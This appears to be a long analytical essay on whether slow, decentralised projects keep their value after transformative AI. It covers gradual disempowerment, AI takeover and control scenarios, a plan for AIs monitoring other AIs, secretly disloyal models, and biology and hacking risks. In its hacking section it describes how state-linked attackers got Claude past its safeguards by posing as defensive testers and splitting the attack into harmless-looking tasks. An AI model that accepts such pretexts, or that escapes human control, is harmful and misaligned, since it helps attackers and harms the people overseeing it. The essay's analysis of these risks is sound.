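The danger grows as more people become able to make such a weapon. Suppose one in a million of them would use it in any given year. That implies about one attack every thousand years if a thousand trained specialists can make it, and about a hundred attacks a year if 100 million people can. Careful owners don't offset careless ones, because one attack does the damage whatever the others do.

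Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He says that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require far stronger policing and global governance, including constant surveillance everywhere. Buterin and Naam find this alarming, because whoever ran that system could use it to make their rule permanent.

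But Bostrom also allows for narrower protection. For example, a few closely watched companies could sell made-to-order DNA, so that no one else needs to own a machine that makes it. A period of vulnerability can also end when somebody invents an affordable defence. Buterin wants to develop such defences early, which he calls armouring the sheep instead of hunting down the wolves. Kokotajlo generally prefers this too, but notes that societies deal with murder by hunting murderers, since nobody can wear body armour all day.

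### Firms that no longer need people

A multipolar world could also go wrong even if nobody intended harm. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch told a story in which companies buy software that advises managers. The advice is good, so managers let the software run their staff, and eventually it replaces the managers. Companies that keep people in charge take longer to make deals and lose customers. The automated firms increasingly trade with one another, in mining, construction and manufacturing, until nobody can follow what they are producing or why. They use up or pollute things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on these firms too much to shut them down.

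Critch argues that replacing any one participant would not change the outcome. If a conscientious company stops automating, a competitor takes over its business. Aligning each AI with its owner doesn't help either, because each owner wants their firm to survive, and it survives by automating.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this from firms to the whole of society. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. People steer these systems deliberately by voting and shopping, but much of their influence comes, unnoticed, from the systems' dependence on their work and thought.

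The process could begin with the economy. Wages make up about 60 percent of American output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. AI workers can work around the clock, and a company can copy them for the price of the computing power, without paying payroll taxes or a minimum wage. As firms switch to AI, young people have less reason to train for jobs that may disappear, which leaves firms with fewer skilled people to hire and speeds up the switch.

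People might become richer at first. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share paid in wages falls from 60 to 10 percent. Total wages rise by two-thirds, but because workers receive a smaller share of income, businesses have less reason to care what they want. If land and energy prices also rise tenfold, workers can buy only a sixth as much land and energy as before. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to buy necessities in a rich economy.

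Culture could change in a similar way. A song, a joke or a political idea used to spread only if people liked it enough to repeat it. Once AI systems write much of what people read, recommend the rest and keep them company, an idea can spread because it suits those systems or their owners. People then find it harder to agree on what is happening to them, let alone organise against it.

The state might be the last protection people lose. Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent people whose work it no longer needed. Companies that profit from automation would also have more money for lobbying and advertising, so as citizens lost influence, they would find it harder to prevent further losses.

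*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) critiques two scenarios in which people gradually lose influence, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and notes that they assume AI progress continues without interruption throughout. That assumption is open to doubt, because tens of millions of unemployed voters would have strong reasons to interrupt AI progress while their votes still counted. The outcome would depend largely on whether they acted before governments stopped needing them.

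Gradual disempowerment is not clearly an argument for a single power either. One ruler could stop firms from competing to automate, which is an advantage. But a ruler with an automated economy would need citizens no more than a competing state would, and those citizens could not move to a rival. Gradual disempowerment is a stronger argument for rules that bind all competitors, such as a tax that pays everyone a share of AI profits, than for letting one competitor win.

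### Can people keep the final say?

Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that any arrangement with superintelligent AI would leave people in charge for long. He discusses "handoverism", the plan to let AIs take over and try to make sure they do it well. As far as he can tell, every alternative except not building superintelligence involves something worse or is "severely unstable".

As an alternative, the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using trustworthy AIs to monitor the others and stay ahead of them, keeping any misaligned AI too weak to endanger the world. This is close to Naam's idea of AIs that check each other. Zvi admires Barak's post but says the plan amounts to improving present methods and hoping for the best. The plan would also need a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

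Competition makes such plans fragile. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon observes that organisations keep handing more of themselves over to AI, whatever their original goal, because those that do so succeed. An army that waits for a human to approve each decision may lose to one that doesn't. Even if two countries both want to keep people in command, each has to worry that the other will cheat.

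Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects handoverism. He calls turning government over to AI "a terrible idea" and compares it to autocracy, whose supporters have always promised faster and better decisions. His proposed speed limit on AI's self-improvement would bring his position close to Zvi's exception, at least for a while, but only if competitors observe it too. Zvi has identified a demanding test for Naam's world of many AI powers, which would need a way to keep people in charge that still works when one power cheats, but he has not shown that every alternative must fail.

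### Hacking

Whether wider access helps attackers or defenders more probably depends on the field. In computer security, Naam expects defenders to win in the long run, but he thinks attackers have a temporary advantage and intrusions will get worse first.

He also points out that many attacks use closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few. The hackers told Claude that it was helping a security company with defensive tests, and split the work into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used one of Alibaba's open-weight models to generate commands for searching infected computers. The team suspected a group linked to Russian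 military intelligence.

The main difference came afterwards, when Anthropic could close the hackers' accounts and warn their targets. In the Ukrainian case, a hosting service could have blocked the requests, but the attackers could also have run the model on their own machine, where nobody could watch or stop them. Restricting access therefore makes misuse easier to detect but doesn't prevent it. It also does nothing about a developer's own mistakes, such as those that led to the pauses of 2026.

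Defenders have gained as well. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a contest for programs that find and fix software flaws automatically. Of the flaws the organisers had planted, the finalists' programs found 54 and fixed 43. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task. The contest required teams to release their programs as open source, so a volunteer project can use them too.

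But writing a fix is quicker than getting everyone to install it. Suppose the share of affected computers without the fix halves every 30 days after its release. An attacker who takes a month to work out how to exploit the flaw can still attack half of them, while an AI that takes one day can attack 98 percent.

AISI found that open models lag four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, which could give defenders time. If defenders used a closed model to find a flaw on the day the model came out and released a fix at once, about 6 percent of computers would still be vulnerable after four months and 1 percent after seven. This works only if defenders, including the volunteers who maintain software that everyone uses, get the closed model early. Old hospital equipment and factory controllers, which nobody updates, would remain vulnerable.

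Buterin expects that, over decades, software developers will come to run the best flaw-finding AI on their code before anyone else sees it, leaving attackers little to find. His evidence is weak, a chart of falling error rates compiled by an AI research tool. He has a better argument, which is that a defender can fix a flaw once for every user, while an attacker has to keep finding new ones. He accepts that flaws will remain where people can't say exactly what they want a program to do, and in less important software, where companies would rather add features.

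### Biology

Wide access to expertise is more dangerous in biology than in software, provided AI really helps beginners do the work. Defenders can fix software by sending out an update. An attacker needs only one working disease, and to stop it defenders may have to make, test and deliver billions of doses of a vaccine.

Trial results have varied depending on what was measured. In 2025 Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who could also use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 percent. But the groups were small, and a good plan can still fail in a laboratory.

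In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The tasks were harmless but together represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic code. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core steps, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement with AI, but the plausible range ran from a slight disadvantage to a 2.6-fold improvement.

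The trial is the better evidence about beginners, and it suggests that manual skill was still a serious obstacle in 2025. It can't rule out a large effect, and it provides little evidence about newer models or about trained biologists, who already have the manual skill.

Defence has to reach nearly everyone to stop a very infectious disease. Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, prompt testing threefold and stronger immune responses by half again, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity, so this would bring the number just below one and the outbreak would shrink. But if the measures cover a share *p* of contacts, the number becomes

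15 × (1 − *p* + *p*/18)

which stays above one unless *p* is at least 99 percent. For a disease that each person passes to three others, 71 percent would be enough. A few rich cities with clean air could slow a pandemic down, but stopping one would mean refitting buildings around the world, which takes many years.

Until then, the case for restricting access is much stronger in biology than in hacking. Access can be limited without restricting every AI model. DNA companies can check orders and customers, as Bostrom suggests, and developers can leave dangerous biology out of an open model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered the data for small models this way, and the models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing material. Filtering is only a partial answer, because a user who already had the information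 could still put it in a question and get help with it.

### What a stable world of many powers would need

To be safer, a world of many AI powers would need leading powers that can't pull far ahead of the rest, AIs whose failures have different causes, and defences that reach ordinary people. People would also need to keep some power when the economy no longer depends on their work. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth centre of power alongside people, states and companies, with checks among all four. The proposal starts from liberal democracy, so it is little help in deciding how to balance Chinese and American AI. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls for many legitimate centres of oversight and for communities to be able to adapt AI to their own values.

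Slow, decentralised projects could supply the defences against hacking. Debian's maintainers already send security fixes to users everywhere, whichever government or company they support, and cheap AI that finds software flaws makes this work more valuable. Nothing comparable exists for biology. Decentralised software such as a public blockchain can't clean the air, but open research on filters and vaccines could help countries that don't trust each other's suppliers.

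Decentralised training could make AI failures less alike, but only if the groups use different data and methods. INTELLECT-2 was trained from one of Alibaba's models, so it probably makes many of the same mistakes. Groups that train from scratch are less likely to repeat another developer's mistakes, but their models are much less capable, and a model that is years behind may be unable to check the work of more advanced ones.

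Ethereum's contribution is harder to judge. Buterin's payment system for AI agents would let them trade without relying on one company, but Ethereum doesn't check whether an account belongs to a person. Kulveit and colleagues warn that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, and those systems could hold money on Ethereum too. The same openness that protects a dissident from her government could help Critch's automated firms trade without people. Users could write rules that require a human owner for some purposes, but a competing network could omit those rules and attract the business.

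Rivals might also record promises about chips or training runs on a shared ledger that neither side could secretly alter. Somebody would still have to inspect the data centres to check whether the entries were true, and neither America nor China would let a volunteer network do that.

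## What slow-built work would still matter after transformative AI arrives?

A volunteer network that can't inspect data centres may still be useful for other things. How useful it would be after transformative AI arrives depends on who is in control by then and what people originally needed it for.

In the survival model, *c* is the share of a project's value that remains if AI arrives first. People might then keep control, with power either spread among many countries, companies and groups or held almost entirely by one government or a small circle. Or they might lose control to AI systems. A project's *c* is the average share of its value that it would keep across these three outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a payment network would keep 80 percent of its value if power is spread, 10 percent if it is concentrated and none if people lose control. Someone who thinks the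 three outcomes are equally likely gets a *c* of 0.3. Someone who gives them probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent gets 0.51.

Some parts of a project can keep much more of their value than others after transformative AI arrives. The table gives rough judgements of how much each part would still be worth to ordinary people.

| What the project has built | Power spread widely | Power concentrated | People lose control |
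|---|---|---|---|
| Code and features | Little | Little | Almost nothing |
| Tests and specifications | Much | Some | Almost nothing |
| Proofs and cryptography | All of it, or more | Some | Almost nothing |
| Neutral rules for payment | Much, if anyone needs them | Little | Almost nothing |
| Trust and communities | Much | Some | Little |
| Unfinished research | Some | Some, if the rulers want it | Almost nothing |

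The last column is bleak because it counts only value to people. AI systems might go on using a reliable ledger, but that wouldn't benefit the people who built it. Work that makes this outcome less likely can be extremely valuable, but its value comes from what it does beforehand, so it isn't carry-over.

### Code becomes cheap to reproduce

In May 2026 a programmer used dozens of copies of Claude to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, in 11 days. People download Bun more than 22 million times a month. It had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves when they have finished with it. Mistakes in releasing memory caused many of Bun's crashes. Another language, Rust, rejects most such mistakes before the program can run.

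In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to rewrite Bun in Rust by hand. Claude's work on the rewrite would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents a line. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

He began by spending about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. After that, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes in it, and a fourth corrected them. None of the code worked at first. The copies fixed the errors that the Rust compiler reported, then kept revising until the program passed Bun's whole test suite on every platform. The suite makes more than a million checks. Bun's developers had written it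 in neither Zig nor Rust, so it could test both the old program and the new one.

The first stable release with the Rust code came out on 20 August, according to the Bun team's release notes (2026). Prisma, an outside company, had already tested an early version. The old Bun had a memory leak that pushed it past 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds of the test. The leak was gone in the new version, which stayed below 120 megabytes for 4,096 rounds.

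The port also introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. In one of them, Claude translated a Zig command into a Rust command that looks almost the same. The Zig command always runs the code inside it, but the Rust command leaves that code out of released programs. As a result, a feature for web developers failed in some projects, although every test had passed.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust tests that had missed so many bugs in the old code to check a million lines of unreviewed new code. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, so he isn't a neutral judge, but it's a good question. Part of the answer is that the Rust compiler catches many memory errors that the tests had missed. It can't catch misunderstandings like the one above, and about 4 percent of the new code is in blocks where Rust relaxes its memory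 checks.

The port is strong evidence that AI can reproduce a program when somebody has already defined what it should do, but much weaker evidence that AI can design one. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists what a repeat would need: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and the willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. Money can be found quickly, but the knowledge and the tests take years to build, and they are what carried over from the old version of Bun to the new one.

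A project's tests are sometimes useful to a competitor. Bun is meant to replace Node.js, an older program run by an open community, and its developers measure it against tests that Node's contributors wrote. According to the Bun team, Bun 1.4 passes 3,743 of these tests, 1,517 more than version 1.3. A slow, open project has thus contributed the standard used by a rival that an AI company owns.

Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded that "Programming languages used to be LOCK IN" and increasingly aren't. If he is right, a project that survives mainly because it would take a lot of work to replace should have a *c* close to zero.

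Blockchains would also benefit somewhat from cheaper software. Ethereum relies on several independent client programs that must agree exactly about the ledger, and AI could make it much cheaper to write and maintain more of them. But a bug that would only annoy a web developer could cause an Ethereum client to reject transactions that other clients accept. If the same AI model wrote all the clients, they might share the bug, and the network would agree on an incorrect ledger.

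### Proofs and cryptography

A formal proof covers every case, including those nobody thought to test. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

Proving software correct might become more valuable when attacks get cheaper. Much ordinary software is safe only because breaking it costs more than a thief could gain. Suppose it costs $100,000 to find a usable flaw in a small payment program whose users hold $20,000 between them. Attacking it would lose money, but if AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the attack becomes profitable. A sound proof that nobody can spend money without the right key rules out flaws that would let a thief do so, however cheap the search becomes. The carry-over of a program with such a proof could even be above 1,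 meaning that it is worth more after AI arrives than it would have been in an unchanged world.

A proof shows only that software meets its specification, and only if the proof's assumptions hold. A proof that The DAO's code would run as written couldn't have prevented the 2016 theft, because the flaw was in the code itself. Proofs also usually assume that the processor works as described, but in 2018 researchers revealed that most modern processors could leak secrets through small differences in timing.

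Cryptography similarly holds up against attackers who merely have more resources. Guessing a 128-bit key means trying up to 2¹²⁸ possibilities. A machine that tried 10²⁰ of them a second would need about 100 billion years to try them all, and one a million times faster would still need about 100,000 years. An attacker would have to find a weakness in the method instead, which is possible. The digital signatures that blockchains use rest on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard, and a large quantum computer would break many of these signatures.

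If power is spread widely, this work helps a small country or company keep its secrets from a much richer rival. It helps people less under a single ruler, because the police can demand a password or bug a phone without breaking any encryption. The ruler would also want verified software, since a proof that protects a hospital's computers from sabotage could also protect an automated police force.

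### Would AI agents use Ethereum?

According to Coinspeaker, the payment and deposit system that Buterin proposed for AI agents in February would also let them settle disputes without a central intermediary. Some of the technology exists, so it's possible to check who is using it.

The payments mostly rely on x402, a protocol that Coinbase launched in May 2025. It uses response code 402, which the designers of the web reserved for paid content in the 1990s but never put to use. The protocol lets an agent pay a server without anyone opening an account. The agent asks the server for something, such as an answer from an AI model, and the server replies with code 402 and a price. The agent then repeats the request with a signed payment attached, and an intermediary checks the signature and records the transfer on a blockchain.

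By September 2026 this had happened about 165 million times, totalling more than $50 million, according to the Chainalysis figures in FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). The largest category was access to AI models. Visa gives an adjusted total of $15 million over about 110 million payments, though the periods and methods may differ. Even the higher figure is less than a third of Anthropic's revenue for one day in mid-2026. TRM Labs finds that most x402 volume doesn't come from AI agents, since anyone can write an ordinary script that pays the same way.

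The system is also less neutral than Buterin's vision. Most of the payments run on Base, a network that belongs to Coinbase and settles on Ethereum. They typically use USDC, a dollar-pegged token that its issuer can freeze. A government that wanted to stop an agent from trading could start with Coinbase and the USDC issuer rather than Ethereum.

An agent also needs to know whom to trust. The ERC-8004 standard provides three public registries for this, one for agents' identities, one for reviews and one for independent checks of their work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and review on three networks from the launch in late January to 13 May.

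| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who appear to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid reviews once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | 5.5 cents | 0.4 cents | 0.3 cents |

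So of some 173,000 registered agents, about 12,000 were offering anything. On Ethereum, nearly half had arrived in bulk, in just 446 transactions.

The registry stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but they can open another account and review from that. Reviewers can attach proof that they paid for a service, but don't have to. Making the proof compulsory might not help much, because an owner could pay his own agent, get the money back and lose only the transaction fee. Deposits would be a better deterrent, since a cheat would lose money, but somebody has to judge whether the work was good. The registry for independent checks is meant to help with this, but Xiong and colleagues found no sign of it on the three networks.

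Other counts gave similar results. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (2026) calls early adoption on Ethereum "registration-heavy but operationally shallow". OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that 95 percent of the agents on Ethereum's main network had no clients by 9 June, and that agents seldom reviewed one another. One person who replied to the study wondered whether it missed a lot of activity, because agents can deal with each other without recording anything. OB-David agreed, and thought Ethereum's high fees made the problem worse, since agents are much more active on cheaper networks such as Base. These cautions are fair, and the standard is only a few months old. But Base also had the highest share of apparently fake reviewers of the three networks, so moving there doesn't solve the trust problem.

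*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) concludes, more modestly, that a blockchain can make particular claims checkable. Anyone can confirm that a payment took place, but not that the seller is honest. That would still be useful to companies in rival countries that don't accept each other's banks or courts. It's unclear whether it's useful enough to beat the banks and card companies. Visa has contributed to a competing protocol for payments by machines.

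If people lose control, a ledger may not protect their property, even if AI systems depend on it to trade with each other. Those systems might respect human property on the ledger because robbing one group of owners would alarm the rest. But they could also make an exception for humans, much as European colonial powers enforced contracts among their own subjects while taking land from people whose claims they didn't recognise. Even if the ledger listed a person as the owner of a house, someone would still have to be willing to remove any robots occupying it.

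### Trust takes time

AI might write a rival to Debian in weeks, but the rival would lack Debian's thirty-year record of not betraying its users. Before newcomers can join, existing Debian developers normally confirm who they are, often by meeting them in person. The fake reviewers on ERC-8004 suggest why such checks may become more valuable. Once one person can easily pose as a thousand, people will have more reason to rely on relationships they formed earlier.

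A patient attacker can fake a relationship too. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan did useful work on XZ Utils, a compression program found on most Linux systems, and eventually became one of its maintainers. In early 2024 Jia Tan added a back door. It reached Debian's testing edition before Andres Freund, an engineer, noticed that logins had slowed by about half a second and investigated. The deception took more than two years, but an AI could pose as a hundred helpful volunteers at once. A community's trust will be more reliable after transformative AI arrives if its members check contributions as well as who made them.

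Trust and legitimacy constrain only those who need other people's cooperation. After the theft from The DAO, Ethereum's community decided which version of the ledger most people would keep calling Ethereum. If power stays spread out, such agreements will still matter because companies and governments will want the users who come with them. But a ruler with an automated army could govern without those users' cooperation.

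Such a ruler might still keep the software but not the principles of the volunteers who wrote it, as North Korea did. It built its official operating system, Red Star, on Linux and added a feature that marks files so that the state can trace who has passed them on.

Communities also have some value that doesn't depend on influence. People kept going to chess clubs after a computer beat the world champion in 1997. If AI systems took control and left humans alone, some people might go on maintaining Debian because they enjoy each other's company.

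### Research that nobody has time to finish

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that work can keep its value even if the people doing it have no hope of finishing it. He is writing about AI alignment research, some of which, such as decision theory, might take people decades. If AI systems take over research long before then, somebody will still have to tell them what to work on, and people can direct them better along lines that are already partly understood. With a half-finished theory, people have something definite to ask the AIs to complete, and so rely less on the AIs' own judgement about what is worth pursuing.

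Nesov therefore wants as much partial progress as possible in the years or months before AI takes off. Unlike Ord's case for a portfolio, his argument doesn't depend on a good chance of long timelines.

Charbel-Raphaël, who replied to the post, thinks that a half-finished theory is better than nothing but that short timelines probably make such research about ten times less useful. Deep theory takes time away from testing current models and from policy. The theory might also be wrong, and could then mislead the AI researchers it was supposed to guide. He suggests that a smaller amount of reliable advice, perhaps on methods or on how to verify results, might be a better starting point. He also suspects that the argument appeals to people because it lets them keep doing what they were already doing.

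The last point is serious, but a tenfold loss weakens the case for the slower project less than it might seem. If the loss means a *c* of 0.1 for both projects, then with a three-year median wait the eight-year project must be 2.8 times as good as the two-year one, compared with 4 times if *c* is zero.

In other replies to *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, commenters question whether the AIs would take up the work. If the leaders of AI companies don't respect a line of research, their AI workforce probably won't pursue it, so one commenter advises researchers to concentrate on credibility. Another answers that outsiders could do the work with models they pay to use, because no company is far ahead and at least one will probably keep selling access to models close to its best. Several people doubt that this access would last, because the companies may keep most of their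 computing power for their own research or restrict the best models to large, vetted customers. If progress speeds up, even a 90-day-old model might be far weaker than the newest one.

One commenter thinks the whole plan fails because the AIs doing the research would themselves be misaligned. If so, any plan that relies on giving them a theory and trusting the result would fail. That risk also strengthens the case for the kind of seeds Charbel-Raphaël prefers, since people who can check an answer have less need to trust whoever produced it.

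### From research to institutions

Part of an unfinished protocol is information that can help an AI, much as a half-finished theory can. This includes its specification, its tests and the record of why developers rejected other designs. The Bun port worked because Sumner had this kind of material to hand over. In this respect, Nesov's argument extends quite well to infrastructure, and the long public arguments about Ethereum's design may be more useful to a future AI than the resulting code.

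The argument fails for anything that only elapsed time can produce. One reply to Nesov gives the example of research on ageing, much of which consists of recording very slow changes in the body. An AI might analyse the records brilliantly, but it couldn't go back and take a blood sample in 2026. A protocol's history of unchanged rules is similar, because nobody can add years to it afterwards.

Institutions also depend on other people accepting them. An unfinished theory may still be partly useful, but a payment network that few shops accept is little use to anyone. An AI could draft rules for a new standards body in an afternoon, including sensible appeals procedures, but the body would have no authority until companies had followed a few rulings they disliked.

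This suggests that people who expect capable AI soon could postpone some of the engineering until it is cheap, as one of Nesov's commenters proposes, and spend the intervening years recruiting users, settling disputes and building a record. The plan is risky because the AI could arrive late or be too expensive for volunteers. It also fails if nobody joins a network whose engineering isn't ready.

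### A power that can ignore the rules

None of this would constrain a power with a decisive strategic advantage. It could seize the computers that run Ethereum, cut the cables between them and arrest the maintainers. A valid signature shows who authorised a payment, but a government with an unbeatable army could refuse to honour that payment. The payment network would keep working only to the extent that the government allowed it.

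A government with less power than a singleton can struggle to shut down a decentralised network. In 2021 China, which then hosted close to half of Bitcoin's computing power, banned Bitcoin mining. The network's total computing power fell by about half, but the ledger kept working, and by the end of the year miners elsewhere had made up the loss. Many had shipped their machines abroad, which would be impossible under a singleton because it would control every country.

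A protocol therefore has to take effect before anyone gets that far ahead, when even a delay can matter. In the earlier example of growth that feeds on itself and then hits a ceiling, the leader has about four months before its rivals catch up, so a one-month delay uses up a quarter of that time. Verified software in power grids and military networks could block some of the fastest attacks. Private ways of using AI would let journalists and opposition parties organise without relying on a company or government that might be planning a coup.

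Public ledgers could also make it harder to slip a secretly disloyal model into government service. After testing a model, auditors would publish its cryptographic fingerprint on the ledger, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. Any ministry could then check that it was running the same model. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal a hidden loyalty that the auditors had missed, and it would be useless if the plotters controlled the machines that did the checking.

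These defences work only if people are already using them. If only half the controllers in a power grid have verified software, an attacker can target the other half. A private AI service that opens a year after a coup is too late to defend against it.

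## Can a slow project speed up when it has to?

Bitcoin's SegWit and Taproot upgrades took 21 and 46 months from proposal to activation. But when the ledger accidentally split in March 2013, the people running the network repaired it in about seven hours. A defence against fast-moving AI is useful only if it is ready in time, so its value depends heavily on how fast a slow project can move under threat. A test of this began for Bitcoin and Ethereum in December 2026, when the American government warned that discoveries by AI companies affected some of the cryptography in use.

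### Where the time goes

A protocol change goes through five stages. Somebody designs it, programmers write the code, other people check it, the community agrees to switch, and users adopt it. The table gives the approximate length in months of each of the first four stages for three large upgrades. The stages overlap, so the boundaries are partly a matter of judgement.

| Upgrade | Proposed | Activated | Design | Coding and checking | Agreement and preparation | Total |
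|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegWit (Bitcoin) | December 2015 | August 2017 | Under 1 | 10 | 10 | 21 |
| Taproot (Bitcoin) | January 2018 | November 2021 | 16 | 17 | 13 | 46 |
| The Merge (Ethereum) | January 2014 | September 2022 | 53 | 50 | 1 | 104 |

SegWit changed how Bitcoin stores signatures, which fixed a flaw and made room for more transactions. The code was ready in October 2016, but it would take effect only after miners signalled support in 95 percent of blocks over about two weeks. For months only about a third of blocks carried that signal, partly because many miners wanted bigger blocks instead. Some users then announced that from 1 August 2017 their software would reject blocks from miners who didn't signal. Companies and miners negotiated a compromise, and the remaining miners began signalling in July.

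Hardly anybody opposed Taproot, which introduced a new kind of signature and made complicated payments more private. Developers still spent about half a year arguing over how to activate it, because they didn't want to repeat the fight over SegWit.

The Merge replaced mining with proof of stake, in which people who have deposited ether agree on the ledger's contents. Buterin published an early version of the idea in January 2014. In June 2018 researchers dropped a partly built design and started again. The community had agreed on the goal years before the final software was ready, and the switch then took three weeks.

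If AI cut the time for design, coding and checking to a tenth, SegWit would take 11 months, Taproot 16 and the Merge 11. Even if AI did all the technical work instantly, Taproot would still take 13 months. AI might also struggle to speed up some of the checking. Before the Merge, the new Ethereum system ran beside the old one for 21 months with real money at stake, and simulated attacks can only partly replace that kind of test.

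AI could help people agree by summarising objections or testing how a change would affect each application. That wouldn't have settled the SegWit dispute, because the two sides understood each other fairly well and wanted different things. Groups can also vote more quickly on an ordinary website than on the blockchain, but Balietti and colleagues point out that the organisers might not honour the result and that somebody could tamper with the website's database.

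Adoption can be the slowest stage. Bitcoin's SegWit upgrade took roughly two years after activation to reach half of transactions, because wallets and exchanges each had to switch. Ethereum's Merge, by contrast, required nothing from ordinary holders.

### Seven hours in March 2013

On 11 March 2013, a miner running version 0.8 of Bitcoin's software produced a block that many older versions couldn't process. Computers running the new version accepted the block and the others rejected it, so the network split into two ledgers. People could spend the same coins on both, and one user did so with about $10,000 to see whether it would work.

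About 60 percent of the mining power was on the new version's ledger, so the split wouldn't have ended by itself. A few developers met in a chat room and decided to abandon that ledger, because many merchants and users still ran the older software. They then needed the miners to switch, and most miners belonged to pools, which combine many people's machines under one operator. The operators of two large pools, BTC Guild and Slush, went back to version 0.7, and the older ledger overtook the newer one. Miners on the abandoned side lost about 600 bitcoins in rewards.

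The developers couldn't order anyone to do this, but a handful of people made the decision, and the pools' members had almost no say. Arvind Narayanan, who later studied the chat logs, concluded that centralised decision-making had saved the day. The lasting repair took longer, as developers released a temporary patch a week later and users of the old software had until mid-May to upgrade.

The rescue was fast because nearly everyone wanted a single ledger and only a few miners lost money. After the theft from The DAO in 2016, Ethereum's community took 33 days to adopt new software, and some people refused. An emergency speeds up agreement when people share a goal, but it can't make a change acceptable to people who will lose from it.

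Emergency repairs can also require secrecy. In September 2018, Bitcoin's developers released a fix a day after receiving a report of a bug that could crash other people's computers. They waited another two days to reveal that miners could also have used the bug to create bitcoins from nothing. If they had published everything at once, attackers would have known how to exploit the bug before most users had upgraded.

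### The warnings of late 2026

In November, Anthropic had new results on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards designed to resist quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models produced the research. Anthropic sent drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published the papers on 30 November, after a weekend of rumours that an AI company had broken the internet's encryption.

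Anthropic's attack hadn't broken the two standards, which rely on problems about lattices, or grids of points in many dimensions. The attack would use a quantum computer to solve some of these problems, and would eventually beat earlier methods as the lattices grew. But stronger versions of the standards add more components of a fixed size, so they don't grow in the way that would favour the attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, calculated that breaking even the weakest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. CIRG expects others to improve the attack, but its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) still recommends switching to the standards.

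AI had already helped weaken another scheme, a proposed quantum-resistant signature method called HAWK. An Anthropic researcher developed an attack on it with the Mythos Preview model, and Anthropic published the attack in July.

On 2 December, the NSA, America's electronic intelligence agency, and two other government bodies said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". They did not consider this an "immediate and widespread threat", but wanted industry and government to upgrade quickly. The NSA separately told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then supported the government's advice in a two-sentence statement,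 reproduced in Google's *Supporting the U.S. government's guidance on post-quantum cryptography*.

### What remains unconfirmed

Neither statement named the affected systems or described an attack. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's research. In its guidance, the NSA left the lattice standards in place and told operators to remove several older methods, including some that cryptocurrencies use. But those methods were never approved for national security systems, and the NSA did not call them broken in the guidance.

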